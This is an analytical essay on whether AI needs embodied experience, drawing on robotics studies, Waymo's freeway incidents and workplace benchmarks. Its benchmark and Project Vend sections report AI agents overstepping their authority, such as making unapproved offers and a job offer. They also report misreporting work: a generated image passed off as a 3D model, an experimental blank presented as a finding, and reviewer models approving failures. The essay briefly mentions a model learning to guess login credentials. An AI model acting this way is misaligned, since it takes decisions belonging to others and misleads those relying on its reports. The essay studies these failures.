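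For a second *Project Fetch* report the next summer, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. It finished four tasks in under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for robotics.

Claude still couldn't get the robot to bring the ball back. It positioned the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. People could do this with a handheld controller after some practice, because they watched where the ball went and adjusted. But when the human volunteers had to write a program to retrieve the ball, they also failed, despite their physical experience. A colleague with more robotics experience succeeded, so Claude and the volunteers may have lacked knowledge of robot programming rather than physical practice.

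In both experiments, the models chose where to go, and the robot's own software controlled the motors. The models' task was closer to steering a wheelchair than to physical work such as lifting someone into one.

### What robot experience gives a language model

*Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) is still the clearest test of whether physical experience improves a model's general understanding. It used a simulated household.

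Xiang and colleagues collected two kinds of experience. In one, a search program looked for actions that would achieve a goal, such as putting a fork and a plate on the table. It gained two points for each part of the goal it achieved and lost a tenth of a point for each step. In the other, simulated people wandered and acted at random while the software kept track of every object. They turned these records into written exercises, such as planning a chore, counting the objects in a place, or listing the rooms an apple had passed through.

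They then trained four language models on the exercises. The accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, rose from 30 to 67 percent on counting, and its score for tracing an object's path rose from 34 to 99 out of 100. Across 18 tasks, the models' scores improved by an average of 64 percent over their starting values. The training did not include some of these tasks, such as picking out the object unrelated to making coffee. The models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

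This experiment is weaker support for the necessity view than it seems. The language models only read accounts of what a search program and some wandering characters had done in the household, and never acted there themselves. The result is therefore evidence that a text-only model can learn from records of experience. The experiment also lacked a comparison with models trained on an equal amount of ordinary writing about housework, or on similar puzzles made without a simulator.

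Some of the improvement depended on practicing the particular skill being tested. When the researchers left out the planning exercises, the smallest model's planning score fell to 14, below the 21 it had started with. But the same model counted better when they left out the counting exercises. These models are old and small, so the results may not apply to current ones, which have far less to learn from simple stories.

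Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-R1.5*, used much more data. They trained a vision-language model with eight billion parameters on more than 15 billion tokens, many of them from recordings of real and simulated robots. Software turned the recordings into questions about distances, the next step in a task, or which part of an object to hold. The software also skipped, swapped or repeated steps in correct plans to teach the model about mistakes. The model scored highest on 16 of 24 tests of such skills, ahead of much larger systems, including GPT-5.4.

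This result is good evidence that robot recordings teach the skills those tests measure, but weak evidence of a broader gain, because the training questions covered the same kinds of skills as the tests. This model, too, learned from recordings, so someone who holds the sufficiency view could cite the result as support.

Other researchers have looked at how learning to move affects the vision-language part of a robot's model. When the model produces a poor movement in training, engineers can let the correction change the whole model or only the part that generates movements. *VLAFlow* reports that changing the whole model works markedly better, perhaps because the corrections contain information about what actions lead to. Ai and colleagues instead keep corrections to the movement-generating part from changing the vision-language part, which makes training more stable, though the vision-language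 part still learns from movements represented as tokens. *VLAFlow* measured success only on robot tasks, so its result doesn't show that the model understood anything else better.

Developers often worry that robot training will damage a model's general abilities. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) describes a model that was also trained to answer questions throughout its robot training, to preserve its ability to reason. Black and colleagues kept web data in the final phase of training for a similar reason. Any specialized training can cause such losses, so these precautions don't count against physical experience in particular. But they suggest that any broad improvements from robot training are too small or unreliable for developers to depend on.

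There is therefore little direct evidence. Nobody seems to have given a leading model extensive robot experience and then compared it with an otherwise identical copy without that experience on, for example, advice about dressing a resident. Existing results don't support the view that AI needs embodied experience, but they hardly test it, because even the best-trained robots have had very little experience compared with a person.

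The evidence is better on whether experience gained in one body is useful in another. Physical Intelligence recorded people folding laundry with small, light robot arms. Ai and colleagues then had their model fold shirts with a much larger and heavier pair of arms, for which they had no laundry recordings. The model succeeded in 80 percent of attempts. It gripped the cloth from straight above, while the people steering the small arms had often tilted the gripper.

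Ten expert operators, also new to folding shirts with the larger arms, succeeded 81 percent of the time. They worked by remote control, so the comparison doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person using their own hands. But the result is some evidence against the view that what a system learns about handling objects is tied to the body it learned in.

### Why legs are ahead of hands

Robots could get far more experience in simulations, where falls cause no damage and thousands of copies can practise at once. However, they perform worse when they apply what they learned in a simulation to the real world, a problem called the *sim-to-real gap*. The gap tends to be much smaller for walking than for hammering.

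To simulate walking, a program has to represent a few stiff leg segments, the motors and the contact between feet and ground. Engineers don't know exactly how slippery a real floor will be, so they vary the friction, the slope and the robot's weight between practice runs, which makes the real floor one more variation. The robot can also use each step to correct the error in the last one.

Hammering a nail involves details that are much harder to simulate. The handle shifts in the grip, and the blow is over in a few thousandths of a second. Whether the nail goes in or bends depends on the angle of the blow and the grain of the wood. A robot that has practised on simulated nails that always go in straight won't have learned what to do with a bent one. Pulling a wool sleeve over a stiff arm is even harder to simulate, because the cloth stretches and catches, and the resident may pull away.

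Simulations are better for teaching robots where to move than how hard to push. Yuan and colleagues found that even crude simulations were good enough for teaching their model the path a hand or an object should follow, because the path depends on the general shape and direction of the movement.

In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, Asséo and François Candelon (2026) describe a race in Beijing in August 2026 in which a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. The winning time a year earlier had been 21.5 seconds. But the robot couldn't stop and crashed into the padded barrier beyond the finish. Asséo and Candelon explain that the software for balance has improved quickly, while the software that turns perception into action still handles unexpected situations badly. This order of progress doesn't fit Moravec's evolutionary explanation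 very well, since walking is a far older skill than using tools.

### Experience that someone has to record

If simulation can't teach robots to use their hands, robots have to learn from real movements, and few recordings of those exist. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025) that the text and video used to train chatbots already existed. Companies that build humanoid robots, by contrast, have to pay people to perform tasks while cameras and gloves record them.

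The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the shortage of robot training data a "100,000-year data gap" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). A person would need that long to read all the text used to train large language models. Goldberg adds that eight hours of paid demonstrations yield only eight hours of data. Generalist has collected 500,000 hours of physical interaction, or about 57 years.

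Goldberg's figure illustrates the shortage vividly but is a poor estimate of how much data robots need. It has much the same weakness as LeCun's comparison of bytes, because an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels don't teach the same amount. Physical Intelligence's robots managed in unfamiliar homes with 400 hours of closely relevant recordings, because so much of what they needed to learn carried over from other robots' data and the web. Some people who emphasize the shortage also profit from it. Lichtenberg interviewed the founders of Dexory, who blame a lack of data for slow progress in robotics and sell data their warehouse robots collect.

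Robots can also produce some of their own training data. Ai and colleagues trained their model on recordings of earlier models' attempts, including failures, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Adding lower-quality human demonstrations also improved the model's laundry folding when these labels were included, but could make it worse when they weren't. This is a modest step toward Silver and Sutton's idea of AI learning from its own experience, although people still provided the labels for quality and mistakes.

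In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch, and that robots can't learn it from videos without touch data, no matter how many they are trained on.

Better sensors would help, but they are hard to build. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but these sensors don't survive heavy use. Some robot hands have at least as many joints as a human hand, but none also matches its sensitivity, strength and reliability.

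Physical Intelligence's results suggest that Brooks's argument doesn't apply to every task that requires skilled hands. Its robots have simple two-fingered grippers, and the model receives only camera images and joint positions, but they can fold laundry, peel vegetables and make espresso. Vision may be enough for these tasks because the camera shows when a shirt has slipped, and the robot can try again. If a robot is pulling on a person's stiff arm, however, it has already pulled too hard by the time the camera picks up a wince.

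### How often robots succeed

Videos are a poor guide to what robots can do. Newman notes that a company may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or arrange the scene to avoid whatever its robot can't handle. Measured success rates are more informative. Ai and colleagues report that their robots often succeed more than 90 percent of the time on tasks from their training, and between 60 and 80 percent of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. They caution that with so much training data, they can't be sure which tasks are really new.

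A success rate of 90 percent is impressive for research but low for daily work. If getting a resident ready takes ten tasks and failures occur independently, a robot that succeeds at each task 90 percent of the time would complete all ten only about 35 percent of the time. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) make a similar point in *What “Safe Robot” Means* about a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it would make 100 mistakes, which could be deadly in a hospital.

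Most robots at work in late 2026 avoid this problem by doing one task repeatedly. According to Rachman and colleagues, about 5 million industrial robots are in use, mostly for jobs such as painting cars or assembling circuit boards. They cite a projection that companies will ship about 82,000 humanoid robots in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. However, higher shipments don't show that humanoid robots work well, and they remain unreliable.

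Asséo and Candelon estimate that robots will restock shelves and serve customers within five years, and provide general help at home in 10 to 15 years. Asséo helps sell robots in Europe, so he has a stake in optimistic forecasts. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life in five to 10 years. Two years earlier, he had thought it might take 10.

Newman lists context among the things robots lack. He asks how a robot would know whether a hitch in a nursing home resident's stride is normal for her or a sign that she is about to stumble. A robot could have an excellent body and still need someone to tell it which is true.

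### Waymo and the highway patrol

Driverless cars show what extensive physical experience can and can't provide. Waymo's cars sense the road and act on it, so they are embodied in every sense used in this debate. By June 2026, they had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, or hundreds of human lifetimes of driving. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

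Independent researchers also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and cars. Remote staff also step in when a car has trouble.

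On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were driving in front of traffic to slow it down or hold it back. The company said nobody was hurt and the cars hadn't hit anything. It had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, but the corrections it made then had not solved the problem.

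These incidents show that a system can steer, brake and avoid collisions extremely well and still mishandle situations that depend on social context. A driver who comes up behind patrol cars spread across the freeway needs to know that the officers have closed the road on purpose and have the authority to do so. People usually learn this from living in a society with police, and many could work it out the first time they saw a traffic break. A language model that has never driven could probably explain it too. The incidents don't refute the necessity view, however, because it holds only that physical experience is needed, not that it is enough.

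Sataua's report doesn't give a technical cause. If the car failed to recognize the patrol cars, better vision might fix the problem. If it recognized them but treated them as slow traffic, more experience of ordinary driving would probably help very little, because traffic breaks are rare and drivers may pass nearly all other slow vehicles.

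## Evidence from AI at work

An AI agent that answers email does no physical work. If it does an office job badly, the obvious explanations are that it lacks information about the workplace, fails to use information it has, or isn't skilled with the software. Someone who thinks embodied experience is necessary can still argue that people learn tact and judgment by living among others, and that a system without such a life will lack them. Recent tests of AI at work bear on all of these explanations.

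Most older tests left out other people. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's technical difficulty from its organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains once someone has supplied the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from the people around the task. In their example, a human resources employee has to find the official start date of staff who joined in a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. These sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential. Of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, only 118 claimed to include any organizational difficulty, and work with colleagues was nearly absent.

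### A workday among simulated colleagues

In each of the 100 tasks in *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent takes over someone's job for one simulated day. The jobs come from 60 occupations, including customer service, auditing and logistics. The agent starts with a name, a position and a folder of the documents that any newcomer would get, such as the firm's handbook. Work then arrives by email, chat and calendar. The agent's 482 colleagues are also language models, with their own roles, authority and goals, and they can pressure the agent, refuse its requests or withhold information from it.

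The researchers decided what to test, had AI coding agents draft thousands of tasks, then picked and revised the final 100. These contain 566 checks, each describing one thing the agent must or must not do. The researchers called a check technical if the agent could pass it alone with what it had been given, and organizational if the right action depended on the agent's relationship to other people. Eleven leading models attempted every task three times. On average, they passed 92.8 percent of the technical checks and 69.7 percent of the organizational ones. Their lowest pass rate among the organizational checks was 61.3 percent, on those that required discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private.

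In one task, the agent acted as the programming director of a TV station. A network broadcast had displaced a show that mattered to an advertiser. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, at its highest reasoning effort, updated the listings and told the other departments. On two of its three attempts, it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. It later tried to withdraw one of these offers, but the advertiser already knew the new time. On the other attempt, it waited for approval and passed every check.

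Astra 6.2, the best of the eleven models, solved 84 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50 percent all three times. The lower figure matters more to an employer, who needs the work done correctly every time.

The agent could have known that the offer needed approval, because the rule was in the advertiser's contract, which the agent had in its files. Barres and colleagues made sure that the information needed for every check was somewhere in the simulated workplace. The agent had the same files and no body on all three days, so neither can explain why it got the task right on one day and failed on the other two.

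On checks of discretion and fairness, the most common failure was revealing a secret while refusing to share it. For example, if the resident's daughter asks whether her mother really likes the lilac cardigan, replying "I'd rather not get into that" suggests that she doesn't. This accounted for 20 percent of the failures on these checks, and for 29 percent among the three strongest configurations.

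Barres and colleagues also had five of the models review completed workdays without seeing the checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the days that had failed. When the models let a failure pass, they didn't mention it in 47 percent of cases, and in 39 percent they described the act that had failed and approved of it. All five approved both days with the premature offer every time they read them. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that the slot was the director's to schedule. These models seem to misunderstand where one person's authority ends, and reminding them to double-check might not correct that.

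With higher reasoning effort, the agents failed to take a required action 30 percent less often, but took an action they should have avoided only 10 percent less often. Models with higher scores on a broad index of capability also did better on most checks (a correlation of 0.87), but the correlation was much weaker for keeping confidences (0.30), which was measured with only 36 checks. The difference between the two correlations was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the models they had used to select the tasks and two newer versions of those models.

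### What professionals did in the same jobs

If discretion comes from living among people, professionals should be much better at it than language models. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals take the agent's place, and graded them on 27 of the tasks using the same checks as for the agents.

| Checks passed (%) | Professionals | Average agent | Astra 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69 | 95 | 98 |
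| Organizational, except discretion and fairness | 53 | 74 | 95 |
| Discretion and fairness | 56 | 57 | 80 |

The average agent scored well above the professionals on everything except discretion, where its one-point lead is too small to distinguish from a tie. The professionals kept confidences and treated colleagues fairly about as often as the average agent, and less often than the best one, even though they had bodies, careers and decades of dealing with other people. The agents' low discretion scores are therefore poor evidence that they lack something lived experience would have given them.

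The comparison wasn't fair to the professionals, though. They arrived at a company they had never seen, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, while the agents could read as much as they liked without losing time. People in a hurry are more likely to say the wrong thing. An AI assistant also helped the professionals on 126 of the 186 workdays, so their scores partly reflect a model's judgment. But the choice of tasks favored the professionals, because Barres and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of four models had failed it, and they didn't select any tasks for being hard for people.

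The professionals commented on 286 of the checks they had missed, and thought they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them in their own jobs. They may have judged themselves generously, but the claim is believable. Someone who has worked at a TV station for years knows what the sales manager cares about. A care assistant who would never mention the cardigan on her own corridor could easily make a similar slip on her first morning in another home. This suggests that the experience that helps is social and local, gained in a particular workplace, and that general life experience is a weak substitute.

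The simulated colleagues are a more basic limitation because they may be more patient or cooperative than real ones. The agents' scores did not change significantly when other language models played the colleagues, but that only shows that the models are interchangeable in these roles. The researchers also have a commercial interest. Barres works for Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page promotes other tests built with those experts. Mercor could benefit from the conclusion that discretion "has to be measured on its own", though it is less clear how it would benefit from the finding that agents outperformed professionals on most of the checks.

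### Freelance projects with everything in the brief

Another test involves almost no teamwork or missing information. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the original brief and files, which the freelancers supplied and which should therefore contain enough information to do the job. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The researchers left out physical work, teamwork and projects that required contact with the client.

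Even so, the best agent in October 2025 produced acceptable work for only 2.5 percent of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest scores from Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, are 21.25 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of this rise probably comes from larger budgets and a better setup. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. The limit later rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents could also work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent critiqued their drafts. None of these changes gave an agent a body or more information about the client.

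Mazeika and colleagues sorted the rejected work of the 2025 agents by what was wrong with it. An agent's work could have several faults:

| Fault | Share of AI work affected (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6 | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7 | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6 | Empty files |
| Inconsistent | 14.8 | A house that looks different in each view |

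The incomplete and unusable work suggests that the agents had trouble with software and didn't check their results. Noticing that a video is far too short doesn't require a body. The house that changes from one view to the next is more like the spatial weaknesses that models show in written tests. But an agent that builds a proper 3D model gets consistent views automatically, so skill with the software would fix this too.

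Poor quality is the hardest fault to explain. One client wanted a ring redesigned with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but its rounded prongs still looked unprofessional. A jeweler who has set stones by hand might spot this immediately, but so might someone who has studied enough close-up photographs. In a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. This shortcut would be equally deceptive if an embodied agent took it.

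The agents also did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music and testing a real-time game. Both tasks require following sounds or events closely as they happen. Of the failures in the index, these are the most likely to reflect problems with perception and action, though a system could presumably learn either skill on a computer.

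### Tasks that arrive ready to do

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on office tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare the models' work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the benchmark launched, matched or beat the professionals on 47.6 percent of 220 tasks. In a later update, the leading model reached about 74 percent. Models were close to professionals on GDPval at about the time they were failing nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests give models the information the work requires, so most of the difference must come from the work itself.

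The newest model doesn't always score highest. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of GDPval. A gap of that size means GPT-6 Astra would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons between the two. Its lower score may be due to doing less work on each task, since it took an average of 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

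Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that tasks like these are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Data on business use only weakly supports treating GDPval as a guide to real work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that use of its most capable models grew faster in departments where a new model had improved more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, this correlation could easily arise by chance, and heavier use doesn't prove that the work was good.

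The research group Epoch AI has tried AI on its own staff's work. In the first attempt, in February 2026, Anson Ho gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed them all (Ho, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 percent of the standards for a broader set of tasks. The models' work on every task would still have needed revision. Epoch AI has handed over one simpler job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

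The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first. That suspicion is practical know-how, but researchers acquire it at a computer, by making a few embarrassing mistakes. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, so more examples might not have helped.

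Agents can also answer a client's question correctly but leave out something the client needs to know. In one example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a large tax break. It didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. The omission resembles the gap between what models know when asked and what they list unprompted. Surge AI sells evaluation services, so it has reason to choose striking failures.

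Technical difficulty remains an obstacle alongside organizational difficulty. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on specialist work in fields such as chip design, law and materials science, and the best model scored 12 percent. Barres and colleagues had deliberately kept the technical side of their tasks easy, so the 92.8 percent pass rate on technical checks is weak evidence of how well models do demanding technical work.

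### Copying the best support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the field study that best fits the sufficiency view. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested what the worker should write. It had learned from earlier chats, with extra weight on those of the company's most effective workers.

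Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled gained about 30 percent, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months of experience who didn't. The less skilled workers also began to word their messages more like the best workers did.

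Much of what the best workers did relied on tacit knowledge, and nobody had to interview them to extract it. The assistant's only exposure to customers was through records of how other people had dealt with them. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which an individual worker seldom meets but which appear in the company's records often enough for the assistant to learn from them. We would expect this if a large number of records can substitute for first-hand experience.

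Chat support is an unusually favorable case, however, because the whole job takes place in text that the company records. The workers also decided whether to send each suggestion, so they could stop the assistant from, for example, offering a refund that only a manager could approve. The study therefore shows that software can learn and pass on the habits of skilled workers, but not whether it could have handled the customers alone.

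### Why people are hard to simulate

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that one reason for AI's uneven progress at work is that office work, like robotics, has a sim-to-real gap, a difference between simulated training and real conditions. Code and mathematics are easy to practice in simulation, as walking is for robots. A programming language has exact rules, and software can check a proof, so what a model learns in training also works in real use.

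Lee thinks it is almost impossible to simulate how people react. A lawyer has to judge what a client is holding back, and a salesperson has to notice when a customer is losing interest. If companies can't build good environments for AI to practice these skills, they have to pay people to produce examples, or deploy a system before it works well and let it improve by trial and error. Both are slow and expensive. Lee therefore doubts the common prediction that AI will massively disrupt most professions in 2027 or 2028.

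Lee's argument is about practice with people, which doesn't require a body. A chatbot could get that practice by corresponding with real clients for years, while a humanoid robot that had negotiated only with simulated clients would still lack it. The argument supports the necessity view only if "real-world experience" means taking part in a community.

"Almost impossible" may also be too strong. Language models played all the colleagues in Barres et al.'s tasks, and quality reviewers judged the situations realistic in 105 of 108 reviews. But simulated people can react unrealistically even in a realistic situation. A system trained with them will learn whatever works on them, much as Claude learned to guess login credentials from faulty practice environments. Lee also has to account for the support assistant, which learned from records of real customers without simulation. His argument is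 strongest for work that leaves few records, like a conversation in a corridor.

The results on reasoning effort are consistent with his view. It is easy to reward an agent in training for finishing a report, and much harder to reward it for sensibly not making a promise. Agents trained this way would improve more at acting than at holding back. But Barres and colleagues didn't study how the models were trained, so this is only a possible explanation.

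### Documents, memory and time on the job

Some companies have let AI learn among real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month that year. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers by chat, while staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claude found specialist suppliers quickly, but the shop lost money.

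Very few of Claude's mistakes had to do with the shelves. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. That last mistake does concern bodies, since Claude was confused about whether it had one, but a line in its instructions could have addressed this.

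Claude lost some money at first because it lacked local information, but it also failed to act on what it learned. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. When an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claude agreed and announced that it would drop its discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It could keep notes as a form of memory, but it didn't use them reliably.

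Anthropic then came close to testing whether better records would help the shop. In a second phase later that year, it moved the shop to newer Claude models and added a customer database and clearer information about what each item had cost. It also required Claude to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considered enforced procedures like this among the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but because Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

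Better records did less to help Claude understand what it was allowed to decide. It offered a customer a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the pay was below California's minimum wage. When The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give away its stock, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. These models are several generations old, and a current one would probably run the shop better. But the job offer was much the same mistake as the one with the advertiser's slot, and the two happened more than a year apart.

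There is little controlled evidence on how time in a job affects AI agents. Each task in Barres and colleagues' study lasts a single day, so the agents never get the months that let a newcomer learn a workplace. The agents had the relevant documents and still failed, which shows that documents alone aren't enough. The agents' software doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Devin, a commercial agent with its own tools, solved 35 percent of the same tasks on a single attempt using Claude Opus 5.5.

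Human newcomers learn what they don't know by asking. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench measures whether agents notice that information is missing and ask a useful question. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 80 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65 percent. Asking better questions would help an agent find out a merger date or a resident's taste in cardigans. It would have helped less with the advertiser, because an agent that assumes it can offer the slot has no reason to ask the sales manager.

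## Tests that would tell the two positions apart

Each side can explain almost any single result. If a model gives bad advice about dressing a resident, the reason may be that it has never had a body, or that its training data included too little about dressing people. If it gives good advice, it may have worked out how sleeves and stiff joints behave, or it may be repeating a nursing manual.

*Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025) found that a language model's judgments of language about motion were so close to people's that, apart from small nuances, the study would have reached the same results without human participants. The study calls the explanation a "chicken-and-egg problem". The statistics of words may be enough by themselves, or they may be informative only because the people who wrote the text had moved around in the world, or both.

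High scores don't settle the matter either. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83 percent right. The other uses Newton's formula, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76 percent right. The first program scores higher but has no answer for a time that isn't in its table. Testing on new cases is therefore more informative than better scores on familiar ones.

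Tests like these can't settle every disagreement. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. Its internal state would be the same if it had instead met a similar patient, Alex B. Someone who thinks understanding requires the right history may say that the AI understands only Alex, and no test score could prove them wrong.

### What each position predicts

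The table covers the sufficiency view and the three versions of the necessity view. It assumes that understanding affects performance, so it leaves out Searle's argument.

| Evidence | Necessary in principle | Necessary in practice | Experience as a shortcut | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors as models and recorded data grow | Stop falling, whatever the data | Stop falling where available records run out | Keep falling, but slowly | Keep falling toward the human level |
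| Tasks little described in text | Fail even with complete recordings | Fail because nobody has the right recordings | Succeed after far more data | Succeed if other records or reasoning fill the gap |
| Adding data from a body's actions | Helps only a system that acts for itself | Helps a lot, mainly on poorly recorded tasks | Gives the same skill from less data | Helps no more than other data with the same information |
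| Adding workplace documents | Supplies facts but not understanding | Helps with local rules, not with physical skill | Helps, though experience may teach the same things faster | Fixes most failures caused by missing local facts |
| Contexts that fail | Any that depend on experience, however well recorded | Mainly physical context and unrecorded know-how | The same ones at first, with a gradual recovery | Whatever is poorly recorded, physical or social |

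Supplying the missing record would most clearly separate the claim that AI needs embodied experience in principle from the claim that it needs it only in practice. Suppose researchers measured the resistance of thousands of stiff arms and gave the measurements to a model without a body. If its advice became as good as a carer's, experience would not be necessary in principle for that task.

A practical limit is harder to distinguish from slow progress. An error rate that has stopped falling looks much like one that is still falling slowly, unless researchers test models over a wide range of sizes. The last two columns could also both be true, because a body could be a useful shortcut even if records are enough.

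### Adding bodily data to matched models

One experiment would start with four copies of a pretrained model, all given the same extra text. The first would get nothing else. The second would also get 10,000 hours of film of people handling clothes, tools and kitchenware. The third would get that film along with readings of touch, force and joint position from gloves the people wore. The fourth would get the same film and readings, but with the readings shuffled among the films so that they no longer matched. Researchers would then ask all four copies questions in words, such as whether to pull harder or go back when a sleeve stops at the elbow.

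The shuffled readings matter because an extra training task can improve a model for other reasons. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) compared two models with the same architecture that predicted video of a robot from its actions. One also learned to predict the actions themselves, and it became better at predicting the video, probably because the extra task taught it more about where the robot was in relation to objects. A fair comparison therefore has to give the control copy a similar task.

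The questions must also depend on something that only the readings reveal, such as how two fabrics that look identical catch on skin. Otherwise the model may ignore the readings. Xie and Alanwar gave a robot's control model instructions that conflicted with the usual task. The model followed the instruction in 97 percent of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in at most 1 percent when the arrangement of objects already revealed the task. They recommend training data in which each source contains information that the others lack.

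If the copy with matching readings did best, that would count against relying on text and film. It wouldn't refute the sufficiency view, because the readings are recordings too. To test whether a system has to act for itself, researchers need to compare a system that acts with one that only watches.

### New objects and invented workplaces

Researchers could make 100 new household objects, such as a clamp that holds a sleeve open, and toss a coin to decide whether to document each one. They would write manuals, reviews and forum posts about the documented objects and add them to the training text, but write nothing about the others beyond their names. Because the choice is random, the undocumented objects shouldn't be systematically harder. Existing tests don't rule out that problem, because people may write less about tasks that are difficult to describe.

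The test should include combinations that never appeared in training. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2025) describes an agent in a simple grid world that interpreted individual symbols accurately but failed on a new combination of them, even though combining its own interpretations by the standard rule would have given the right answer. Similarly, a model might correctly describe what the clamp does and how wet wool behaves, but fail to predict that the clamp will slip off a wet sleeve.

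An invented care home would test social and local context in the same way. Researchers would put half of its rules, such as who may change the time a resident takes a tablet, in a handbook. The other half would appear only in how staff behave in recorded conversations. A model that learns only the handbook rules needs better documents, but missing documentation doesn't explain why a model would break rules it can quote, as the agents in CoworkerBench often did.

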